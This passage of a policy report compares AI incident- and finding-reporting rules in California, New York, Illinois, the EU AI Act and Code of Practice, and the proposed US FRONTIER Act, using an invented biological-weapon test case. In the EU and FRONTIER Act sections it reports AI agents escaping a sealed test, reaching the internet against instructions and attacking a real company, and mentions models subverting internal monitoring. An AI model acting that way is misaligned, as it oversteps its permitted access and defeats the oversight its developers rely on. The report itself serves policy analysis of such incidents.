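Those redactions could hide a dangerous finding, even from officials. The developer may remove information to protect public safety, which would probably cover details of how a model helps with a biological weapon. Officials can request the report, but the law lets the developer redact their copy too. Illinois's public-records exemption mentions unredacted audit reports in the state's possession, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, but the audit section does not give officials a right to them.

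The audit is also limited to compliance. An auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework and published the required information. An auditor who saw an alarming test result would have to mention it only if it bore on one of those questions.

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which the state designates "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from conducting a "covered AI audit". According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model helps novices make a biological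 weapon would probably not count as a covered audit.

Developers may still choose an audit because it can reduce their legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the developer and was responsible for the subject of the audit. These rules should make an auditor's conclusions more trustworthy, but they do not ensure that the conclusions reach an authority.

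According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of AB 1405 had confidentiality exceptions that would have let an auditor answer a subpoena or a regulator's official inquiry, and consult another enrolled auditor. These exceptions would not have let an auditor volunteer a warning to a regulator that had not asked. It is unclear how far the signed law keeps that approach. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would instead require outside verifiers to report to the government themselves.

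California may soon go further. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to implement the two laws faster, bringing some deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq reports that, under the order, the new verification organisations may also be placed inside frontier AI companies. How much this would help reporting depends on whether they could tell the state what they found.

### The case for a sole duty

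Legislators in these states argued that developers should have to report, but their statutory findings did not argue that outsiders should be exempt. The California Legislature found that voluntary reporting was inconsistent and that the government needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" from frontier developers. It also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker warned that the alternative was to "allow a handful of actors to evade accountability", the Daily Herald reported.

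There seems to be a reasonable case for requiring only the developer to report, because responsibility is clear, the developer has the most complete information, and officials receive fewer reports.

Requiring a named party to report makes responsibility clear. This would have avoided the uncertainty in the Irregular cases, where it was often unclear from public accounts who had warned the affected companies. But the requirement is less useful if the penalty is weak. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it, and a delayed launch could easily cost more. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine.

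The argument that the developer has complete information is stronger for incidents than for findings. Usually only the developer can tell whether a model subverted its internal monitoring, so an outside tester would often be guessing about the fourth category. Yet the laws require only a short statement, not the full information that makes the developer the obvious choice. The developer may also lack the crucial fact. For example, none of Irregular's clients could see that the others' models had attacked real systems through the same faulty setup.

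Even though only the developer has to report, it may have to notify California, New York and two offices in Illinois about a single critical safety incident once all three laws are in force. Each state can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead, although New York would still require a copy of the federal report. Requiring a tester to report as well would increase the number of reports, but the states have already accepted some duplication so that each has its own information. There is no public count yet of reports made under SB 53. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027.

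California legislators have also become less willing to rely on developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The same concern applies to reporting, because under SB 53 the developer decides whether an event meets a complicated definition, and nobody outside the company has to tell the state if they disagree.

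### The invented case in the three states

In the invented case, no one has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer, so there is no critical safety incident under any of the three states' laws. The developer does not have to report anything before the release, even if it comes to agree with the biologist that the result is serious.

The developer might also argue that the finding is not evidence of a catastrophic risk, because the laws exclude information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The biologist is probably the best person to judge whether the model gave the novices anything they could not have found in a textbook, but none of the laws requires the developer to ask her or the state to hear from her.

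She and the testers could try the public reporting system, but they would have to describe a test result on a form meant for incidents, officials would be free to ignore it, and the developer could sue them for breach of contract. But in California or Illinois, a member of the developer's own safety team who disagreed with the team's view could take the finding to the Attorney General and be protected, provided they had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a specific and substantial danger.

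If nobody does this, the state may first learn about the result from the summary the developer publishes on the day of release. The summary would have to mention that outside evaluators took part, but the developer would write it and could describe the result as minor. A materially misleading account would be illegal unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The developer in this case sincerely expects its safeguards to work, so it would have a good defence.

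## The European Union: reports pass from deployer to provider to regulator

The European Union's 2024 AI Act also gives the developer the main duty to report, but it lets a regulator learn about the most capable models before anything has gone wrong. The Act calls the developer the "provider". A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a hospital with a diagnostic tool.

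The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and for "high-risk" systems, such as tools for hiring staff. Only the high-risk rules set out a full reporting chain from deployer to provider to regulator. A finding that a frontier model can help with a biological weapon would fall under the general-purpose rules, which require only the provider to report.

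### What the provider of a general-purpose model must report

A provider has extra duties if its model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American states. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online text, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Companies plan training runs of this size well in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model before the company has finished training it.

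But the notice only has to show that the model meets the condition. It does not have to include results from dangerous-capability tests, and there may not be any yet. It is useful because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, then knows that the model exists and whom to ask about it. The Commission can also designate a model that the provider did not report.

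*Article 55* requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
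- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law on fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This threshold is lower than those in the American definitions for most kinds of harm, but a test result that has harmed nobody still does not meet it.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exclusion cannot be complete, because the notice under Article 52 may be due during training, but a provider could still cite it to avoid reporting an accident in an internal test. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to refer to planned trials, not to a model escaping from a sealed test.

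### What deployers of high-risk systems must report

Deployers have two reporting duties under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*. If they have reason to think a high-risk system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

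The deployer therefore has its own duty to report to the regulator, alongside the provider's, but it must inform the provider first. If it cannot reach the provider, it also takes over the provider's reporting duty.

The duty to report a risk applies before anyone is harmed. EU lawmakers required hospitals to warn an authority about a diagnostic tool that might be dangerous, but they did not require the same of a company that tests whether frontier models can help with weapons. The tester's warning is arguably more important, because a hospital can at least protect its own patients by switching the tool off, whereas a tester has no control over the model's release.

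The provider must then report the incident to the authority in the country where it happened. *Article 73* gives the provider 15 days, or ten if someone has died and two if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to act and must also inform the European Commission.

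The 15 days can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that is slow to tell the provider could use up the provider's time. The deployer must tell the provider "immediately", which means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The European Commission (2025) left general-purpose models out of that guidance.

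The Act also limits duplicate reports by the same company. A provider that already has an equivalent duty under another EU law, for example on medical devices or financial services, files a report under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights. The deployer and provider still send separate messages about the same event.

### When the rules apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. It took effect on 27 July, three days after publication, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

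| Rule | Who tells whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52, notice of a powerful model | Provider tells the Commission | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 55, serious incidents | Provider tells the AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 89, complaints | Downstream provider tells the Commission | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 90, alerts | Scientific panel tells the AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 73, serious incidents with high-risk systems | Provider tells the national authority, or in some cases the AI Office | 2 August 2026 on paper |
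| Article 26, risks and incidents with high-risk systems | Deployer tells the provider and the national authority | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |

Article 73 probably has little effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the other high-risk duties start later. At the end of 2026, the reporting chain from deployer to provider to regulator was therefore written into law but mostly not in operation. The dates for Articles 73 and 26 come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* and *Article 26*.

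### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 leaves most of the detail to the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way, as activeMind.legal's *Article 55* explains.

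The Code gives signatories 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signatories must describe the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause, whereas California requires only a short statement.

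A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the reporting deadline, at least for critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). This largely avoids the problem Arnold and Llerena found in the American laws, under which a company may need to investigate before it knows whether it has to report.

The cybersecurity category is also broader than anything in the state laws. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives the theft of a model's weights and cyberattacks as examples, so the category would probably include the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on 20 July 2026, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. One of the two models involved was unreleased, but the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released in June, so the exclusion for testing before release would be a weak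 reason not to report. It is unclear whether OpenAI sent the AI Office a report.

Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports and research papers, and give users, downstream developers and other third parties a clear way to report incidents to the company. Outsiders do not have to use this channel, and when they do, the company decides whether it needs to tell the AI Office.

None of these deadlines applies to a capability finding. The most relevant document for such a finding is the Safety and Security Model Report, in which the provider describes the model, its risks and the measures against them. Under the Code, the AI Office must have the report by the time of release, though a company acting in good faith may send an interim version then and the full one up to 15 business days later. This is slightly more lenient than ALLAI's description, which says the report is due before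 the model goes on the market.

The AI Office gets this report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. Illinois, by contrast, lets a developer remove dangerous details from the audit report that the state receives. The provider must explain to the AI Office why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and must also include external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If outside evaluators have written their own reports, the provider must include those reports as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. Officials can then compare the evaluators' reports with the company's summary. Readers of OpenAI's system card could not make that comparison until AISI published its own figures on Astra.

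### What an external evaluator owes the AI Office

The Code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. A signatory is exempt if the model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified. The three American states do not require such tests.

The quality of the testing is less certain. The Code calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these terms to three levels of access, with best practice meaning that testers can question the model but receive minimal information about it. They think this might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. A company could try to defend the same limited access for a much more dangerous model, and the AI Office would then receive an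 outside report that had missed the danger.

The evaluator has no duty to report to the AI Office. The Act defines the "operators" it regulates as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Testing somebody else's model might make a company a deployer but none of the others, and deployers' reporting duties cover only high-risk systems. EU tax law, by contrast, does require some outside advisers to report. The Code does not add a duty for evaluators because only providers sign it. A tester bound by OpenAI's published terms therefore could not use the exception for disclosures "required by law" in Europe either.

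After a model's release, the Code offers outside researchers something closer to a safe harbour. Signatories promise to give some independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them for testing the model responsibly and publishing what they find. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. It would have been sensible to extend a similar promise to reports made to the AI Office before release, when an official could still address the danger.

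### Other routes to the regulator

A panel of independent scientific experts advises the AI Office. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. An alert doesn't require harm or a breach of the law, so a capability finding could justify one. The Commission can then demand documents from the provider or evaluate the model.

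The panel does not have to send an alert, however, and can do so only if at least a simple majority of its members agree, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). It can gather information on its own initiative, but its members would not normally see a confidential test of an unreleased model. Someone who had seen the result would have to tell them, and might break a contract by doing so.

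Article 89 lets downstream providers, companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model, complain that the model's provider has broken the rules. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks complainants to identify themselves and explain why they qualify. A testing company that builds nothing on the model would not qualify, and a downstream provider usually gets the model too late to warn anybody before release.

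Individuals have better protection under the Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 EU law that the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules. The directive covers employees, the self-employed and people who work for contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. They can report to an authority without complaining to the company first. If they have reasonable grounds to believe a report is necessary to reveal a breach, they are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and no contract can take this protection away.

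The directive also protects companies connected with the whistleblower through work and counts the early cancellation of a service contract as retaliation. It therefore goes further than the American whistleblower bill.

The directive's main limitation is that it protects reports of a breach of EU law, and a model's dangerous ability is not in itself a breach. The whistleblower would have to argue that the provider was failing in its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. That argument seems reasonable if the provider had dismissed a serious result without investigating, but weak if it had tested its safeguards thoroughly. The directive also works through member states' national laws, so it may offer little protection to staff at METR, which is American, or Irregular, which is Israeli.

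The Commission runs an anonymous AI Act Whistleblower Tool for people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer. A tester under contract to the provider would probably qualify, and a consultant hired by that tester might.

### Confidentiality and foreign governments

Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that they receive under the Act. This gives a provider less reason to withhold details from the AI Office, but it does not release a tester from its own confidentiality agreement, because it applies only once an authority has the information.

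Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries outside the EU with which they have confidentiality agreements. They think the United States would miss an opportunity if it did not arrange such an agreement. But the provision refers to foreign "regulatory authorities". AISI and CAISI test models but do not regulate them, so it is doubtful whether either could receive such information directly.

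Even within the EU, the AI Office may not be able to share a finding freely. The Digital Omnibus gave it new powers over certain AI systems, such as inspecting a company's premises, questioning its staff and appointing outside experts. But it can use the information it collects this way only for the purposes of the AI Act. It could presumably share a biological finding with a health agency if doing so helped it enforce the Act, but it might not be allowed to share the finding just to help the agency prepare for an attack.

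### Use of the powers by December 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce the general-purpose rules began on 2 August 2026, and it issued requests for information that month. A request does not imply that a company has broken a rule. Unlike a report, a request requires officials to know roughly what to ask for, which is difficult when only the developer and its testers know that a finding exists.

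Outsiders have little evidence on whether the other routes work. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, and the Act does not require it to publish incident reports or alerts. No well-known examples had emerged by December, which could mean that nobody had used these routes or that nobody had made their use public. A published yearly count of reports and alerts would help settle the question.

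### The invented case in the European Union

Suppose the developer in the invented case has signed the Code and plans to launch in the EU on the same day as everywhere else. The AI Office already knows from the Article 52 notice that the model exists. It does not receive an incident report about the biological test, because no harm has occurred.

The finding should reach the AI Office in the Model Report, which would contain both the testers' account and the developer's reasons for thinking the danger minor. None of the three American states guarantees that officials would see both. But the report is due only by the day of release, so officials could go without it for the whole four weeks in which a warning would have been most useful. If the developer sent an interim version first, the testers' account might not arrive until three weeks after release.

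The Model Report might contain only the raw result, without the biologist's opinion, if the developer refused to let her see the transcripts or the testers finished their report before she had read them. It would probably also leave out anything the testers knew about a competitor's model.

She could use the Commission's whistleblower tool during the four weeks, if she qualified and reasonably believed that the developer was neglecting its duties. Otherwise she would have to hope that the scientific panel heard about the result some other way and that a majority of its members voted for an alert.

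The developer could also launch in the United States first. The Model Report is due when a model goes on the EU market, so the AI Office might have no right to expect the report while Americans were already using the model. The office could request information in the meantime, but it would not know there was a biological result to ask about.

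## The FRONTIER Act: an outside verifier must report to the government

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require some outside bodies to warn the government about a dangerous frontier model. Neither the state laws nor the EU's AI Act requires private testers to do this. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Congress had not passed it by early December.

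The bill assigns reporting duties to three parties. A developer must report incidents to the government, while a compliance auditor reports only to the developer. A licensed "independent verification organization", or verifier, must send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time. Most reports go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

### Which developers the bill covers

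The bill defines a frontier developer by the same computing threshold as the state laws. Further duties apply only to companies whose revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months both pass set thresholds.

| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Report incidents; publish a report on each new model |
| Large frontier | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a risk framework, hire a compliance auditor every year, and send summaries of internal-use risks every three months or on another agreed schedule |
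| Very large frontier | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a verifier |

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. A well-funded newcomer with modest sales could therefore train a very dangerous model without a verifier.

### What the developer must report

For critical safety incidents, the bill uses the same deadlines as Illinois: 72 hours for an ordinary report, and 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency if death or serious injury is imminent.

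The bill's definition of an incident is broader than the states' shared definition, because theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the Hugging Face breach was not reportable. Its agents escaped a sealed test and attacked a real company, which looks like loss of control, although the bill does not define the phrase. OpenAI's report would have been due by 23 July, three days after the company identified its agents as the attackers. The reporting period might have started in May, when staff saw agents reaching the internet against instructions.

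The penalty is also heavier than under the state laws. A developer could pay up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

A test result alone would still not count as an incident. As under the state laws, the developer would have to publish its risk-assessment results by the day of release. But if it redacted anything, it would also have to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. This is better than a public summary alone, but it would give officials no time to act before the release.

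### The auditor and the verifier

As in Illinois, the compliance auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own risk framework, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and any state attorney general who has asked for such reports. The requirement to give the Under Secretary unredacted copies seems to cover this report as well. The two provisions are hard to reconcile, but if the requirement for unredacted copies prevails, federal officials would see more than Illinois guarantees its own officials. The auditor has no duty to warn anyone outside the company, and the developer may impose confidentiality terms like those in Illinois.

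The verifier has the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard covers models the developer uses only internally, and it leaves a great deal to judgment.

Obernolte and Trahan seem to have changed their minds about who should report a verifier's findings to the government. Their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, required the developer to report hazards the verifier found, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Under the July bill, the verifier reports directly to the government, so the developer cannot withhold or soften the findings.

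The verifier chooses how often to report, subject to a minimum, and further deadlines apply when it learns something new.

| Type of report | Verifier's deadline | Developer's reply to verifier | Verifier's opinion on the reply | Developer's response to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular assessment | At least every six months | 14 days after receiving the report | 7 days after receiving the reply | 30 days after receiving the report |
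| Supplemental report | 7 days after a triggering determination | 7 days after receiving the report | 7 days after receiving the reply | 21 days after receiving the report |
| Referral of an imminent catastrophic risk | 72 hours after the determination | None set | None set | None set |

The verifier must file a supplemental report when it determines that its earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that the fixes it recommended would no longer be adequate, or that something the developer told the government is no longer accurate. New information, a change to the model or an "emergent" capability can each lead it to that conclusion. A capability finding can therefore trigger a report before anyone is harmed, which makes this the closest thing to a parallel duty in any American law or bill so far.

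These triggers have two gaps. They all refer to an earlier report or statement, so a verifier that has just started work might have nothing to supplement. The verifier's deadlines also start when it reaches a conclusion, whereas the developer's 72 hours start when the developer learns the relevant facts. A cautious verifier could therefore spend weeks studying an alarming result without missing a deadline.

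### Confidentiality and public records

A developer may impose "reasonable" confidentiality terms on a verifier, but only if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A clause like OpenAI's, which requires written approval before any disclosure, could not lawfully block a report that the bill requires. The developer must also give the verifier unredacted documents and access to staff and systems on request. If the developer materially limits that access, the verifier must describe the limit in its report.

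The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can ask for the full report and the evidence behind it. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of each regular assessment within 30 days, but the bill does not require anyone to publish a supplemental report. Keeping a supplemental report private may be sensible while a danger is unresolved, but the public might not learn of an urgent warning for months, if at all.

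Verifiers' reports and supporting materials are exempt from federal public-records requests once the Under Secretary has them. The exemption does not expressly cover developers' incident reports, although the Under Secretary must restrict access to those. State attorneys general can also choose to receive verifiers' reports, and because the exemption applies only to the federal records law, their copies might be open to requests under state law.

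### What a silent verifier risks

The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of a verifier that has not met its obligations, so a verifier that fails to report would lose its licence. It also loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. A written warning is therefore the verifier's best protection, which gives it a powerful incentive to report problems but may also lead it to report trivial ones in case one later proves serious.

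The bill sets no fine for a verifier that fails to report. It forbids verifiers from knowingly omitting material facts, but its civil penalties for breaking the verification rules apply only to developers.

Lawsuits would add little pressure on a verifier to report. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over losses caused by a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the injured person would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some immunity, few organisations might accept the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But the immunity does more to protect a verifier that misses a danger than one that raises a false alarm. The provision does not mention claims from a developer that a mistaken warning stopped a launch. The verifier could answer that the law required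 the report, but the verifier would be safer if the bill explicitly included that defence.

A verifier may hire specialist subcontractors but stays responsible for the whole assessment. For its part of the work, each subcontractor must meet every obligation that applies to the verifier. Read literally, this rule requires a biology-testing company working as a subcontractor to report to the government. However, only a licensed verifier gets the immunity, so the subcontractor may have to report without it. A subcontractor that fails to report also has no licence to lose, although the verifier could lose its own.

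### What the government could do with a warning

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could issue it without notice if the danger were too urgent to allow it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

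If the risk is serious but not imminent, officials have much less power. They can demand another assessment, but the bill does not require the developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations. The developer only has to describe what it has done or intends to do. On the day the bill was introduced, Fathom, a non-profit that supports it, asked for tools to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent (Fathom, 2026).

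### The invented case, day by day

Suppose the developer in the invented case is very large, the verification rules are in force, and the verifier has already reported that the developer's safeguards are adequate. The testers get their result on day 0, the biologist gives her opinion on day 3, and the release is on day 28. The table compares what happens if the verifier hired the testers as a subcontractor with what happens if the developer hired them directly.

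| Day | Testers hired by the verifier | Testers hired by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They find that the model gives novices substantial help | They find the same |
| 3 | The biologist judges the result serious, and the verifier determines that its earlier finding no longer holds | The biologist judges the result serious, and the testers tell the developer |
| 6 | Last day to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, if the verifier also determined on day 3 that catastrophe was imminent | No report due |
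| 10 | Last day for the supplemental report to the government and the developer | No report due |
| 17 | Developer's reply to the verifier is due | No report due |
| 24 | Verifier's opinion on that reply is due | No report due |
| 28 | Release | Release; the developer publishes its own account of the result |
| 31 | Developer's response and the verifier's opinion are due with the government | No report due |

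If the verifier hired the testers, officials learn the result from the verifier at least 18 days before the release. The verifier can examine the developer's claim that its safeguards will block most of the help, because it has access to both the safeguards and the testers' report. But the developer's formal response could arrive three days after the model goes on sale, and the supplemental report does not itself delay the release.

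An emergency order could delay the release, but only if the risk were imminent. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk from a release four weeks away might qualify. The developer would reply that the public would never use the version without safeguards. The verifier would then have to decide whether the safeguards were weak enough to create a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which is harder than judging whether the model helped novices in a test.

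It is unclear whether the biologist herself has a duty to report, because the bill refers to subcontracting with an "organization" and she is an individual whom the subcontractor hired. It would be safest for the testers to include her opinion in their report, so that the government receives it either way.

If the developer hired the testers, neither the testers nor the biologist has to tell the government anything. They have the same evidence and are equally worried, but their client is different. The bill's public reporting system has the same limits as the states' systems, and their confidentiality agreement would still apply.

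The verifier might find out anyway, because it can request any information reasonably necessary for its work. A careful verifier would ask for every outside test report. But the developer only has to provide access "upon request", so it could commission its most sensitive tests privately and share the reports only if the verifier asked. Requiring developers to send the verifier all outside test reports automatically would remove most of the difference between the two columns.

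### Whistleblowers and state laws

The July bill has no whistleblower protection. The June draft would have barred developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no avenue for reporting a violation. An employee could use the public system to report an incident, but the bill would not stop the company from firing her for it. This matters most at developers too small to need a verifier, where an employee may be the only person willing to tell the government about a dangerous test result.

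The bill would also override, or pre-empt, some state law. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes this as matching pre-emption to the functions the federal law would take over. California's and Illinois's protections for developers' employees might survive, since they concern what employees disclose, not what the developer reports. A state could probably also require outside testers to report findings, because the ban covers only obligations on developers.

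It is unclear what "new" means for laws that already exist. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the office apparently expects the bill to replace them. That could leave a gap, because the pre-emption clause has no delayed start, while the Under Secretary has 180 days to set up the federal system for incident reports. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the first suitable one is licensed.

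Critics have sometimes confused the versions. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah state representative Doug Fiefia complained in December about a three-year ban on state rules. That limit was in the June draft, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July FRONTIER Act sets no end date, so his objection that three years is "a lifetime in AI" applies even more strongly to it.

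### Support, criticism and prospects

Supporters mostly praise the use of verifiers. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI, because it licenses organisations to judge a developer's safeguards instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom makes a similar argument and says competing verifiers would improve their methods over time. Fathom has an interest in the outcome, since one of its staff wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that he and his colleagues had developed the verifier model. Competition could also lead developers to shop for a lenient verifier. Conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a licence partly address this risk, but the developer would still choose whom to hire.

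The Washington Examiner reported that some in the industry objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". Labour and safety groups objected more to its pre-emption of some state laws. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, as opposing any attempt to "tie the hands of states". The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest federal regulation of AI yet proposed, but doubted that Congress would pass it without weakening it.

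Trahan has since moved towards the critics' position. On 19 November she outlined a revision that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) adds that the revision would expand independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. That power would largely meet Fathom's request. She had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was still unclear whether the revision restored whistleblower protection or covered testers whom developers hire directly.

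The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with the Science Committee also considering parts of it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Obernolte said at a broadband industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces of his AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December, Saxena reported. It is unclear whether the hearing took place. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), which probably favors Trahan's version over the July text.

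### Rival federal proposals

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law on 2 June. It proposed that Congress adopt the provisions shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws and then pre-empt the states, an approach it called "reverse federalism". CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models for severe risks before release, and large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

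For a biological finding, this plan relies mainly on the government's own test. CAISI might discover the ability that the testers found in the invented case, even if neither they nor the developer reported it. But Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency could easily miss that deadline.

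Khan also warns that Congress might remove state laws before the methods and institutions meant to replace them exist. This criticism also applies to the July bill's pre-emption clause. She notes that the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The blueprint's whistleblower provision, which the FRONTIER Act lacks, depends on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI did not define.

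She questions whether private assessors are needed. She argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent. Using them would avoid the problem of who hired the tester, at least for the official evaluation, but the government would need far more staff and technical access than CAISI has now.

Anthropic published a competing framework eight days after OpenAI's. Khan compares it to aviation regulation, because the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed going further by requiring federal charters for AI companies and testing high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before release. Under either plan, officials who found that a model helped novices with a biological weapon could keep it off the market,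 whereas the verifier in the FRONTIER Act would have to persuade the Secretary of Commerce that a catastrophe was imminent.

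## Proposals for a central office that takes reports from any finder

Under the FRONTIER Act, whether officials hear about a dangerous test result can depend on who hired the testers. A clearinghouse would accept the result from anyone who had it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) contains the most detailed plan for one. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks, universities and outside evaluators, and revised the plan in response to criticism. Interviews are a good way to learn why people stay silent, but they cannot show how often dangerous findings go unreported.

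### From finder to defender

A dual-use capability is one that could cause serious harm but may also help people protect themselves. For example, a model that finds unknown software flaws can help an attacker exploit them or help the software's maker fix them.

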